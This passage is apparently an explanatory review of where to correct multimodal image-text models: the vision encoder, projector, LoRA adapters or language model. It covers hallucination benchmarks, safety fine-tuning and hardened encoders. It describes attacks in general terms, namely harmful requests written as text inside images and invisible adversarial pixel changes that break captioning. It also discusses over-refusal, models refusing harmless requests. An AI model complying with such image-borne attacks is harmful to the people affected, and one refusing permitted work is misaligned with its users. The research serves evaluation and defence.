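# Where to correct a multimodal model's behaviour: vision encoder, projector, LoRA adapters or the full language model

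## What are the parts of a multimodal model, and what does it mean to correct one of them?

A multimodal model is an AI system that works with more than one kind of input. The most widely studied type takes images and text and replies in text, so a user can upload a photograph and ask a question about it. The usual design connects three neural networks in sequence. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a small projector converts those numbers into a form the language model can process, and the language model writes the answer.

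These models have two well-known faults: they sometimes describe things that the image does not show, and they sometimes comply with harmful requests that they should refuse. To repair either fault, a developer must decide which of the three networks to change. The networks differ greatly in size and in how much other behaviour depends on them, so the same repair can have quite different side effects in each.

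### From image to answer

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a man throwing a frisbee on a lawn and asks for a caption. The vision encoder f divides the image into small patches and computes a feature vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. We write v = f(image), where v holds these vectors. Many models use the vision encoder from CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption similar vectors.

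The language model cannot use v directly, because its inputs are word vectors, which have a different length and geometry. The projector g converts v into an input the model can use, x = g(v), which has the same length as the word vectors. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, an early open model in which g multiplies v by a single matrix. Other models use a small network with a few layers.

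From this point the language model handles the projected vectors as if they were words. It receives x and the user's text as a single sequence and predicts the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer a₁, a₂, … is a product with one factor per token:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ᵢ p(aᵢ | x, question, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the image, through x, and on the words already written. After "a man throws a frisbee to his", the word "dog" is a likely continuation whether or not the photo contains one.

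The language model has parts of its own. *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes its final state as the sum of the input vectors and everything the layers add to them. Each layer adds the output of self-attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. A developer can therefore train only the attention weights, or only the feed-forward weights, and leave the rest of the language model unchanged.

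The language model is much larger than the encoder or the projector, and its size varies more than a hundredfold between models, while encoders stay at a few hundred million weights. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an encoder of 417 million weights to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion, through a projector of about 50 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the language model's size. They also attached the same encoder to much smaller language models from the Qwen3 family. The smallest of these has 4 billion weights, about ten times as many as the encoder. Encoders in Google's open Gemma 4 family are in the same range, with 150 million weights in the two smallest models and 550 million in most of the larger ones (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026).

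### How the parts learn to work together

Developers rarely train all of this from scratch. They take an existing encoder and an existing language model, which has usually had safety training on text, and train them to work together. LLaVA does this in two stages, and later work often refers back to its recipe.

In the first stage, Liu and colleagues trained only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions. The encoder and the language model were frozen, meaning that their weights did not change. Training adjusted the projection matrix until the frozen language model assigned high probability to the right caption. The second stage, visual instruction tuning, updated both the projector and the language model on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions about images. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to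 the images. The encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so LLaVA's encoder is CLIP's, and training the projector or the language model cannot recover a detail of the photo that CLIP discards.

Other developers freeze different parts. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector, but they note that in most current models the encoder and language model are trained together. Google kept Gemma 4's encoders frozen during pre-training. This history affects how to interpret an experiment on corrections, because retraining an encoder that has never adapted to its language model is a different intervention from retraining one that has.

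A developer can change the chosen part in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all its weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights frozen and trains small matrices added alongside them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) showed in *LoRA* that a developer can merge these matrices into the model after training or subtract them again. Developers commonly use either method on the language model during visual instruction tuning.

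### What a correction changes

A correction is a deliberate change to the model meant to repair a fault, and its location is the part whose weights or activations it changes. Activations are the intermediate values a network computes while it runs, and a developer can shift them without altering any weights. A separate filter on the model's inputs or outputs changes none of the three parts, so it is not a correction in this sense.

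If the model captions the frisbee photo "A man throws a frisbee to his dog" when there is no dog, the error is an object hallucination. One correction is to retrain the encoder so that the features of a dark bag on the grass no longer resemble those of an animal. Another is to retrain the projector to pass the same features on differently. A third is to train the language model on pairs of accurate and inaccurate captions until it stops adding a dog merely because dogs often appear with frisbees. Any of these might correct the caption for this photo, but their side effects differ. Changing the encoder alters the features of every image the model processes, whereas changing the language model may also affect what it writes when there is no image.

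The wrong caption alone is not enough to identify which part needs repair. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how flaws in perception pass through the later stages and surface as hallucinations in the answer. When visual detail is missing, the model tends to substitute whatever its pretraining made probable. An error that begins in the encoder can therefore look exactly like one that begins in the language model.

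An example of the safety fault is a model that sees a photo of household chemicals on a shelf and gives instructions when the user asks how to make a poisonous gas from them. The corrected model declines. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) distinguish this case, a harmless image with a harmful instruction, from one in which the image itself is harmful, such as a hateful meme. Their dataset, VLGuard, covers both. The image can make a difference even when the text alone reveals the harmful intent. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) tested LLaVA-1.5 on malicious questions paired with either a random image or a relevant one. With random images, attacks succeeded about 5.1% of the time for illegal activities and 2.3% for hate speech, and relevant images raised the rates considerably. A correction could therefore target the refusals themselves, in the language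 model, or the way image content reaches the language model.

### Measures of grounding

Grounding is the degree to which an answer is based on what the image shows. Two measures of it are common in the literature, and they test rather different behaviour.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced, looks at captions that the model writes freely. It has two versions:

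CHAIRᵢ = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The frisbee caption mentions a man, a frisbee and a dog. One of the three is not in the image, so CHAIRᵢ is 0.33, and CHAIRₛ for this single caption is 1. Rohrbach and colleagues give a real example with the same scores, a caption that put a woman with a phone on a nonexistent bench. That caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, while a correct caption that left out the bench scored 0.54, which illustrates why hallucination needed its own measure.

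CHAIR covers only the 80 object types annotated in the MSCOCO image collection, so it doesn't count invented objects outside that list. Its scores also depend heavily on how much the model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA first for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. The captions grew by about 40% and CHAIRₛ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A correction that only shortens a model's captions will therefore look like better grounding, so a CHAIR result reported without caption lengths deserves some suspicion.

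Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a steadier alternative. It uses yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The common version uses 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole collection ("popular"), or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the image ("adversarial"). For example, an adversarial question might be about a dog when the photo shows a frisbee but no dog.

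Because half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always agrees scores 50% accuracy. Early models nearly did this. On the random version, LLaVA answered "yes" 95% of the time and scored 54%. Studies usually report accuracy or F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms).

Many of POPE's labels are wrong or ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked all 500 images by hand. Of the questions whose official answer is "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous; among the "no" questions the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. Correcting the labels changed the ranking of 17 open models by average F1, with InternVL2.5-26B dropping from first to tenth and Ovis2-4B rising from third to first. The original averages all fell between 85.7% and 90.1%, so a correction to a model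 that gains a point or two on POPE may not be a real improvement. POPE is also a weak test of long descriptions, since a model can correctly answer that an image contains no dog and still mention one in a caption.

### Measures of safety and of general ability

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zong and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a fixed set of refusal phrases. This test is easy to compute but can misclassify answers. It counts gibberish as a successful attack, and an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. They therefore checked their results with Llama Guard, a model that classifies the content of answers. Other studies use an AI judge from the start. In *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), for instance, the judge decides whether the answer provides the substantive help that the user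 asked for. Because studies define success differently, attack success rates from different benchmarks are not comparable, even for the same model.

Over-refusal, the opposite error, means refusing harmless requests. XSTest, a text benchmark that Zong and colleagues use, contains 250 safe questions that superficially resemble unsafe ones. For example, a model should explain how to shoot a photo, even though it should refuse to explain how to shoot a person. For images, researchers often use VLGuard's harmless questions and count an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a list. *Compositional Unalignment* points out that this list includes phrases such as "self-care" and "harm reduction", which can also occur in helpful answers, so the resulting rates are upper bounds.

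Some cases fit neither category well. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 models to describe images that had a harmful instruction written in them. Describing a picture is an innocent task, so they count a flat refusal as over-refusal. Their ideal response is a "safe completion", in which the model describes the image and warns about its content without passing on harmful details. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time. GPT-5 refused less than 3% of the time but gave a safe completion in only about 2% of cases, and the highest safe-completion rate among the 18 models was 12.9%. A model can clearly have a low refusal rate without good judgement. It is debatable whether every refusal here is a mistake, and Ren and colleagues concede that repeating the text carries some risk.

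Held-out forgetting measures damage to abilities unrelated to the training. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on five skills in turn, such as counting and reading clocks, then tested them on eight unrelated benchmarks, including questions about charts, documents, diagrams and everyday scenes. Held-out forgetting is the change in the average score on these benchmarks. Their main model, LLaVA-OneVision, started at 76.4, so a held-out forgetting of −10 would leave it at 66.4.

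### Three tests for a location

A correction that works on the examples used to train it has shown very little. Three further tests make it possible to compare locations.

- **Does the correction hold on new and manipulated inputs?** A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests about ordinary photos may still obey the same request when someone writes it out as text inside an image. Ren and colleagues also rotate their images, shrink the lettering and add noisy backgrounds. Adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly and often invisibly to make the model err, are a harder trial.
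- **What does it cost in general ability?** Held-out forgetting answers part of this, and over-refusal answers another part. A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero and no use.
- **Does it survive later fine-tuning?** Anyone can train an open model further, often for reasons unrelated to safety or grounding. The test is to measure the fault after the correction, fine-tune the model on something else, and measure again.

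To attribute a difference in results to the location of training, a study must vary only the location and keep the base model, training data and evaluation the same. Few studies do this. Zhu and colleagues did, by training the encoder, projector and language model separately on the same tasks, although they were teaching new skills rather than repairing faults. Even this design cannot completely separate the effect of location from that of capacity, because a projector has millions of adjustable weights and a language model has billions.

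### Models that do not divide neatly

The three-part picture fits some recent models poorly. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with updates through 2026, describes a shift towards "native" multimodal models, which learn from text, images and often audio or video together in one network. It places recent GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Kimi models in this group. According to the survey, the projector in such families becomes smaller, spreads across the network or disappears. Native models can still have a separate encoder. The survey counts Gemma 4 as native, yet its models have a separate vision encoder, except for the "unified" 12-billion-weight version.

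Whether a separate encoder is worth having is still unsettled. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that encoder-free models consistently outperformed models with an encoder at the same total number of weights, though the gap narrowed considerably when the encoder stayed at 300 million weights and the language model grew. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), which trained models from scratch and varied one design choice at a time, found that encoder-free models lagged on visual understanding, even when the language model was enlarged by the encoder's full size. Adding vision-only weights to the language model's earliest layers closed the gap, and those layers then performed about as well as a separate encoder trained from scratch.

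In a model of that kind, a developer who wants to correct perception would have to change those early layers, which are nominally part of the language model. Results from three-part models apply there only by analogy. Nearly all the published evidence on where to correct a model comes from open-weight systems, many of which are small and most of which combine an encoder, a projector and a language model.

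## Which part causes descriptions of things that are not in the image, and which repair helps most?

When a model describes a dog that isn't in a photo of a frisbee game, the caption alone doesn't show whether the error came from the vision encoder, the projector or the language model. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested each part of LLaVA separately and attributed the errors to the encoder and the projector, not the language model.

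Their measurements are informative but don't fully support that conclusion, and the repairs based on it improved grounding only slightly. Changes inside the language model have reduced invented objects in captions much further, although in one of the two cases below, a good part of the improvement came simply from describing less.

### Testing each part separately

To test the language model, Jing and colleagues replaced the image with a written list of its objects, taken from MSCOCO's annotations, and asked the usual POPE questions. With the image, the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA answered between 85.1% and 87.4% of the questions correctly, depending on the type of absent object. With the list, its language model scored between 99.7% and 100%, and the 13-billion-weight version also scored above 99%. Visual instruction tuning seems to account for some of this accuracy, since Vicuna-7B,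 the text model LLaVA is based on, scored only about 93% with the same lists.

Jing and colleagues tested CLIP, LLaVA's vision encoder, without the rest of the model. CLIP uses an image half and a text half to score how well an image matches a sentence. Each image came with two sentences of the form "There is a dog in the image", one true and one false, and CLIP passed if the true one scored higher. It passed 83.3% of the time when the absent objects were random, 87.3% when they were popular and 86.0% when they were adversarial. Guessing would give 50%. CLIP scored only 61.6% on attributes, such as whether the dog is red, and 60.2% on relations, such as whether it is standing on the table. The attribute and relation questions come from QA-VisualGenome, a benchmark the team built from detailed image annotations.

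The projector has two jobs, so it had two tests. It should preserve the visual information in the features, and it should convert them into something the language model can use. For the first job they defined the usable information that features Φ carry about a label Y as

I(Φ → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Φ)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the features. H(Y | Φ) is the uncertainty that remains when the best classifier of some simple type reads them. If the projector g loses nothing, then I(v → Y) = I(g(v) → Y). In practice, this was tested by training a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the features before and after the projector and comparing its accuracy. On three standard image-classification datasets, accuracy for the 13-billion-weight LLaVA fell from 96.3% to 96.2% (CIFAR-10), from 81.8% to 81.0% (CIFAR-100) and from 72.0% to 70.8% (ImageNet). The largest relative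 loss was under 2%.

The projector did much worse at the second job, aligning image features with words. Jing and colleagues compared the projected features of an image with the language model's embeddings of its caption, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was between 0.03 and 0.06 across three caption collections and both model sizes. They concluded that the projector keeps the visual information but fails to align it with the matching words, and that this could be one cause of hallucination.

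### What these tests leave open

A complete list of objects is a far easier input than any image. The list contains the explicit answer to a POPE question, so the model only has to look up a word. Projected image features hold evidence of varying strength, some of it faint, which the language model has to combine with its expectations about what such scenes usually contain. The near-perfect score shows that the language model uses clear written evidence, but the model could still rely too much on those expectations when the visual evidence is weak.

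Jing and colleagues' results on attributes and relations also suggest that the language model can be ruled out as the cause, at most, for errors about which objects are present. When they supplied the correct objects, attributes and relations in writing, the language model in the 7-billion-weight LLaVA still answered only 68.3% of attribute questions and 63.2% of relation questions correctly. It had scored 67.6% on relations with the image, so it did worse with accurate text. The 13-billion-weight version improved from 56.4% to 84.3% on relations, but was still wrong about one time in six.

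An imperfect list gives a better idea of what perception would have to supply. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, used an object detector to add the name and position of each detected object to the prompt. On POPE, this raised the score of MiniGPT-v2, another open three-part model, from 83.3% to 88.8%, and that of LLaVA-1.5 from 85.2% to 89.9%. These gains are substantial, but both scores are still about ten points below the score with annotated lists, which is roughly what one would expect from a detector that makes mistakes.

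The CLIP test has a different weakness, which is that CLIP's matching score can understate how much information its image features contain. LLaVA-7B scored 87.4% on the random questions, four points above CLIP alone, although all its visual information comes from CLIP's image encoder. The matching score compares a single summary of the image with a single summary of the sentence, whereas LLaVA's language model receives features for every patch. Some of CLIP's errors may also come from its text encoder, which LLaVA does not use. LLaVA's language model can also gain a few points by guessing from context, since a randomly chosen object often doesn't fit the scene.

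The projector probes used datasets in which each image has one main label, so they can miss the loss of details that captions get wrong, such as a small object in the background. The cosine result is even harder to interpret. LLaVA answers most POPE questions correctly with a similarity near zero, so its language model has evidently learned to use projected features that don't resemble caption words. If low similarity were a main cause of object hallucination, raising it should help a good deal, and Jing and colleagues' repairs test whether it does.

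Shang and colleagues concluded instead that the encoder does not cause these errors. They attached a trained detection head to MiniGPT-v2's encoder and compared its results with the full model's answers to 3,000 POPE questions.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 2,396 | 308 |
| Detector wrong | 105 | 191 |

The detector was right in 308 (62%) of the 499 cases where the model answered wrongly. In those cases the encoder's features apparently contained what the model needed, and a later component failed to use it. The detector also failed in the other 191 cases, which is consistent with a fault in the encoder. Shang and colleagues report a higher figure, 74.6%, because they divide the 308 cases by the 413 disagreements between detector and model instead of by all 499 wrong answers. They attribute the failures to the projector, but their experiment cannot establish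 this because both the projector and the language model come between the features and the answer.

The experiment also leaves open the possibility that the encoder causes some of the errors, and changing the encoder does change them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, fitted models with different encoders and showed them pairs of captions, one accurate and one with a deliberate error. A model failed if it assigned the false caption the higher probability. Models with CLIP made fewer errors about whether an object was present. Those with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, did better on colours and actions, and those with Vary, an encoder trained to recognise text, did better on writing in the image. Simply adding or concatenating the features of several encoders often gave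 worse results than using one. Using a small trained network to weight the encoders for each image gave the lowest error rate in all ten categories.

The vision encoder and the parts of the model after it both contribute to descriptions of things that are not in the image. The closest thing to an estimate of their shares is in Shang and colleagues' table, where roughly 60% of the errors arise after the encoder and 40% possibly in it. Those figures apply to one older model and one kind of question.

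### Repairing the encoder and the projector

CLIP's training offers a plausible reason for its weak grasp of detail. CLIP learns to match each image to its own caption rather than to the captions of other images in the same batch. The loss for one image is

L = −log [ exp(I·T⁺/τ) ÷ Σ exp(I·T/τ) ]

Here I is the image vector and T⁺ is the vector of the correct caption. The sum covers the correct caption and all the wrong ones, and the constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Since a wrong caption usually describes a completely different scene, CLIP can reach a low loss without encoding whether there is a fork beside the plate.

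Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, used wrong captions that were harder to tell from the correct one. They gave each image one correct caption and 27 false ones, which GPT-4 produced mostly by adding objects that weren't in the image or leaving out objects that were. The version of CLIP used in LLaVA-1.5 scored the correct caption highest for only 23.3% of images, compared with 3.6% for guessing. They then trained CLIP on 16,000 images, including such captions in the sum above and adding terms that enforce a minimum gap between the scores of right and wrong captions. This raised its accuracy to 88.8%.

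Very little of that improvement carried over to LLaVA. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 with the new encoder raised its F1 on POPE-style questions about NoCaps images, chosen to include objects outside MSCOCO's list, from 80.2 to 82.0 with full fine-tuning and to 83.2 with LoRA. The fully fine-tuned model also said "yes" less often, in 53% of answers instead of 66%, which is close to the ideal 50%. Its precision rose from 71.2% to 80.6%, but its recall dropped from 92.7% to 84.0%, so it answered "no" about more objects that were there. Free captions improved little, with both CHAIR scores falling by 1.5 points or less.

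One likely reason the gain shrank from 65 points to two or three is that LLaVA takes only CLIP's image half, so it loses whatever the text half learned. The repair also lowered CLIP's accuracy from 76.6% to 72.8% on ImageNet and from 52.4% to 43.6% on traffic signs, although it raised accuracy on satellite images. LLaVA's scores on general benchmarks stayed about level. None of these tests measured resistance to adversarial images, for which developers harden encoders by other methods.

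Jing and colleagues applied nearly the same recipe to CLIP a year later and compared it with two other repairs to LLaVA-1.5-7B. One added region-level instruction data, which pairs images containing two marked boxes with captions of the boxes' contents and the relation between them. The other trained the projector with a contrastive loss, which pulls an image's projected features towards the embedding of its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. This stage took 12 minutes and came before the usual training of about 30 hours. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

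| Repair | POPE, adversarial | NoCaps, adversarial | Attributes | Relations | Knowledge (entities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 74.8 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 78.4 |
| Improved CLIP | 85.9 | 75.8 | 67.7 | 67.0 | 77.6 |
| Region-level data | 85.5 | 76.5 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 76.5 |
| Contrastive projector stage | 84.6 | 75.1 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 83.9 |

Every repair changed the adversarial POPE score by less than one point, but such small differences mean little because the benchmark's label errors are large enough to change how models rank. The gains on attribute questions are more convincing, and the largest came from the region-level data. The region-level method leaves CLIP unchanged and trains the projector and the language model through visual instruction tuning, although Jing and colleagues present it as a remedy for the encoder's weakness. If scores on attribute questions improve by four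 points with the same encoder, CLIP's features must already have contained some of the detail needed to answer them.

Contrastive projector training had its clearest effect on knowledge. The last column shows accuracy on QA-FB15k, a benchmark that requires both recognition and facts about the people and places in an image. All three versions of the contrastive training raised accuracy from 78.4% to about 84%, while the repairs aimed at perception lowered it slightly. Jing and colleagues suggest that better alignment gives the language model easier access to facts it already stores. Results on object presence were mixed. The version in which training also adjusted the weight of the contrastive loss lowered the attribute score to 61.0% and the adversarial NoCaps score to 72.2%. Jing and colleagues concede that object hallucination may not be directly related to alignment, which weakens their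 earlier emphasis on the low cosine similarity.

These comparisons also measure the combined effect of each repair and the retraining that follows it. Every variant goes through visual instruction tuning, which adapts the language model to the new encoder or projector. A developer who swapped in the improved CLIP without retraining could get quite different results.

In an earlier study, *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024) generated images designed to provoke eight kinds of error, from object existence to counting, and fine-tuned different combinations of LLaVA-1.5-13B's parts on 960 questions about them. Their best overall results came from training the encoder, projector and language model together, although most repairs at the time kept the encoder frozen. Accuracy on open-ended questions rose from 22.9% to 29.6%, or about 16 more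 correct answers out of 240. Most of the gain came from position and shape. Existence, the category closest to object hallucination, gained one correct answer out of 30, and the POPE score fell from 85.9 to 84.8. The experiment is weak evidence about new inputs because the test images came from the same generator as the training images. Training all three parts also gives the model the most weights to adjust.

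### Repairing the language model's attention heads

Each of the 32 layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model has 32 attention heads, which compute how much each earlier position in the sequence contributes to the current one. Image features occupy some of those positions, so a researcher can measure how much of a head's attention goes to the image as the model writes each word.

In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) used attention to the image to decide where to intervene. They had the model caption 200 images and ranked all 1,024 heads by how much their attention to the image dropped when the model named an invented object rather than a real one. Because this drop could be a by-product of hallucination, they then switched off the shortlisted heads and some others, one at a time, and measured how the probability of the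 invented word changed. They chose to target the 32 heads with the largest effect, which were spread over 19 layers.

They tried two repairs based on these heads. The first was a LoRA adapter that could alter only the selected heads. It was trained on pairs of captions for the same image, one written by a human and one hallucinated by the model, to raise the probability of the human caption relative to the other. The second was a controller that runs while the model writes. At each step it computes g, the average share of the selected heads' attention that falls on the image. If g is below 0.08, it subtracts 10 × (0.08 − g) from the score of every word on a list of object names. The largest possible penalty, 0.8, roughly halves a word's odds.

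On 400 new images, the share of captions with at least one invented object fell from 37.0% to 31.0% with the controller alone, 26.5% with the adapter alone, and 23.0% with both. Using both also reduced the share of object mentions that were invented from 15.6% to 9.6%.

A control experiment suggests that the choice of heads matters. Sandhu and colleagues trained a second adapter in the same way on 32 randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer. On a separate set of 200 images, 40% of its captions contained an invented object, no better than the unmodified model. The adapter on the selected heads reduced this to 10%. This kind of control, which few studies of corrections include, rules out the idea that any adapter of that size would work. It doesn't establish what the selected heads control, which might be the use of visual evidence or how much the model writes.

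Captions from the full method averaged 30 words instead of 61. Object recall, the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions, fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The human-written captions in the training pairs were short, so the adapter learned to make captions shorter as well as more accurate. Sandhu and colleagues therefore set the same maximum length for every method. With a limit of 64 tokens, the unmodified model invented objects in 28.0% of captions and the corrected model in 21.5%. With a limit of 128 tokens, the figures were 51.3% and 21.5%.

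Even under the same token limit, though, the corrected model wrote much less. Caption lengths are closer when the corrected model with a 128-token limit is compared with the unmodified model with a 64-token limit. The corrected model averaged 44 words per caption with a hallucination rate of 21.5%, while the unmodified model averaged 50 words with a rate of 28.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the 64-token limit cuts off some captions, but it suggests that the heads contribute a real improvement of perhaps six points and that much of the rest comes from saying less. For a user who needs to know everything in a photo, such as someone who cannot see it, the lost recall may matter as much as the invented objects.

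### Editing activations while the model runs

Activation edits, which leave all the weights unchanged, have become a popular alternative. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reviews 116 works on correcting a model as it answers. Of these, 48 alter internal states, including 29 from 2026, although the review deliberately concentrates on such methods.

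The simplest version adds a fixed vector to the activations. Its direction comes from the average difference between the model's activations with a clear image and with a blurred or noisy one, using the same text. This direction leads from weak to strong visual evidence, so moving the activations along it should make the answer depend more on the image.

Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Intermediate Representation Edit in Large Vision-Language Models*, built on this idea with a method called HIRE. A single direction for every word can damage the meaning of the sentence, so they trained a small network, the Editor, to separate the meaning of an activation from its signs of hallucination. The Editor then computes a direction Δ for each token and layer. A second small network, the Router, examines the token's activation at the first layer and determines whether an edit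 is needed. If it is, the activation h in each later layer becomes

h′ = h + α·Δ

and otherwise h stays the same. The constant α sets the strength of the edit. Negative values make the model hallucinate more, which is good evidence that the direction really affects the behaviour and does not just accompany it.

With α = 1, the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained an invented object fell from 51.3% to 30.2%, and invented mentions fell from 16.8% to 9.7% of all object mentions. Average POPE accuracy rose from 82.0% to 87.3%. General performance changed little, with the same score on the MME benchmark and a drop from 64.3 to 63.8 on SEED-Bench. Each caption needed about 15% more computation with the Router and almost 60% more without it, for practically the same reduction in hallucination.

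HIRE appears to have reduced invented objects without making LLaVA mention fewer real ones. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, the share of the image's objects that LLaVA mentioned rose from 44.5% to 49.9%, while the share of its object mentions that were invented fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. That is a better balance of coverage and accuracy than Sandhu and colleagues obtained. The benefit depended on caption length. When Suo and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens, the share of captions with an invented object fell only from 20.4% to 15.2%.

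HIRE keeps LLaVA's weights frozen but trains its two small networks on thousands of MSCOCO images. These networks must run alongside LLaVA, so anyone who copies only LLaVA's weights gets the uncorrected model.

### Which faults each location can reach

LLaVA's answer depends on the image only through the encoder's output v. If two images produce the same v, the model gives each possible answer to a question the same probability for both images, regardless of the projector and language model. Suppose a black bag and a small black dog at the far edge of the lawn give identical features. Training the projector or language model can't teach the model to distinguish them, though it can make the model more cautious or make it guess whichever is more common.

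An encoder rarely gives two different images identical features, but pairs with nearly identical features are easy to find. Huang, Guo and colleagues based their test images on pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 in CLIP and at most 0.55 in DINOv2. A later part of the model could in principle use the small difference that remains between such features, but in practice that difference provides very little information. A better encoder, or a second one, helps most in these cases. Errors about colours, actions and printed text are reasonable candidates for this repair, given how much the choice of encoder affected them in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

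Repairing the encoder does little about objects the language model adds because of patterns it learned in training. That part of the problem can be large. In Sandhu and colleagues' experiment, the share of unmodified LLaVA's captions with an invented object rose from 28% to 51% when the token limit went from 64 to 128, although the encoder's output for each image was the same. Longer captions account for some of the increase because they give more opportunity for error and mention less obvious objects. Still, the increase is consistent with Liu, Ji and colleagues' finding that LLaVA's captions barely changed after they repaired CLIP.

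Editing attention heads or activations can correct errors of this kind, as well as errors where the features contain the right evidence but the model gives it too little weight. The 308 questions that Shang and colleagues' detector answered correctly and MiniGPT-v2 did not are probably of the second type. Changing the projector seems to fix a narrower range of errors. Contrastive training helped the model connect what it recognised with its stored knowledge, but the evidence comes from one study of one model.

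When the encoder has missed something, the remaining option is to bring in evidence from elsewhere. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, did this with a separate object detector. They converted its probabilities for a fixed list of object types into an extra input and trained a LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 to use it. At each step they combined the predictions of the trained version, P_f, and the original, P_p:

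P(next word) = (1 + α)·P_f − α·P_p

This exaggerates whatever difference the training and the detector made. In one example, LLaVA described a person cutting a pizza "with a knife and fork". The detector gave the fork a probability of 0.09 and the knife 0.18, and the combined system mentioned neither. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 29.6% to 5.3%. A version without the detector reached 18.1%, so the detector accounted for about half of the reduction. The combined system was slower, generating 10 tokens per second instead of 24, and it depended on the detector's list. Accuracy on adversarial POPE questions rose only from 78.8% to 79.8%.

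These final figures are not a reliable way to rank the repairs, because the same model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, had different starting scores in different studies. Its starting rate of captions with invented objects was 29.6% in Tan and colleagues' test, 37.0% in Sandhu and colleagues' and 51.3% in Suo and colleagues', mainly because prompts and length limits differed. Its starting accuracy on adversarial POPE questions ranged from 78.8% to 85.2%, a wider gap than most of the repairs produced. For captions, the advantage of repairs in the language model over repairs to CLIP is large enough to hold despite such differences. HIRE gained about 21 points, compared with at most 1.5 for the improved encoder, both with LLaVA-1.5 and a limit of 512 tokens. The evidence does not show which location is best for yes-or-no questions about objects, and it is even less conclusive for attributes.

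A developer can get some idea of which case applies before choosing a repair by running Shang and colleagues' comparison, which needs only a detection head on the model's own encoder and a few thousand questions with known answers. If the detector is right where the model is wrong, the encoder's output contains information that a change to the projector or language model could recover. If both are wrong on the same images, a new encoder or an outside source of evidence is more likely to help.

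## Does a hardened vision encoder protect the whole model?

Adversarial alterations to an image that most users would miss bring the caption scores of LLaVA with its usual CLIP encoder close to zero. The most common correction is to harden the vision encoder, which means training it on altered images until the alterations barely change its features.

A hardened encoder protects the rest of the model well from small alterations to an image and partly from stronger ones. Hardening also reduces ordinary performance, slightly or severely depending on how the encoder was trained. It does little to stop a harmful request that comes with an ordinary image, because the encoder correctly passes on what the image shows.

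### Why the encoder is a natural place for this correction

Attacks in these studies can change each colour value in the image by at most a set limit, ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 allows a change of up to four steps. At 2/255 the change is invisible, and at 4/255 a user might notice it by looking closely. Most of the tests assume the attacker has the model's weights and can compute which pixel changes do the most damage, which is realistic for open models.

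Since LLaVA's answer depends on the image only through the encoder's features, an alteration that leaves those features unchanged cannot affect the answer.

Experiments that reuse altered images on a second model suggest that the encoder matters much more than the language model. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered images to fool OpenFlamingo, which has the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model. The same images cut LLaVA's caption score (CIDEr multiplied by 100) from about 115 to 25.5. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) kept the language model and changed the encoder. Images that cut ordinary LLaVA's score to 3.0 left a version with a hardened encoder at 117.4, almost exactly its score on clean images.

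### Hardening CLIP without retraining the rest

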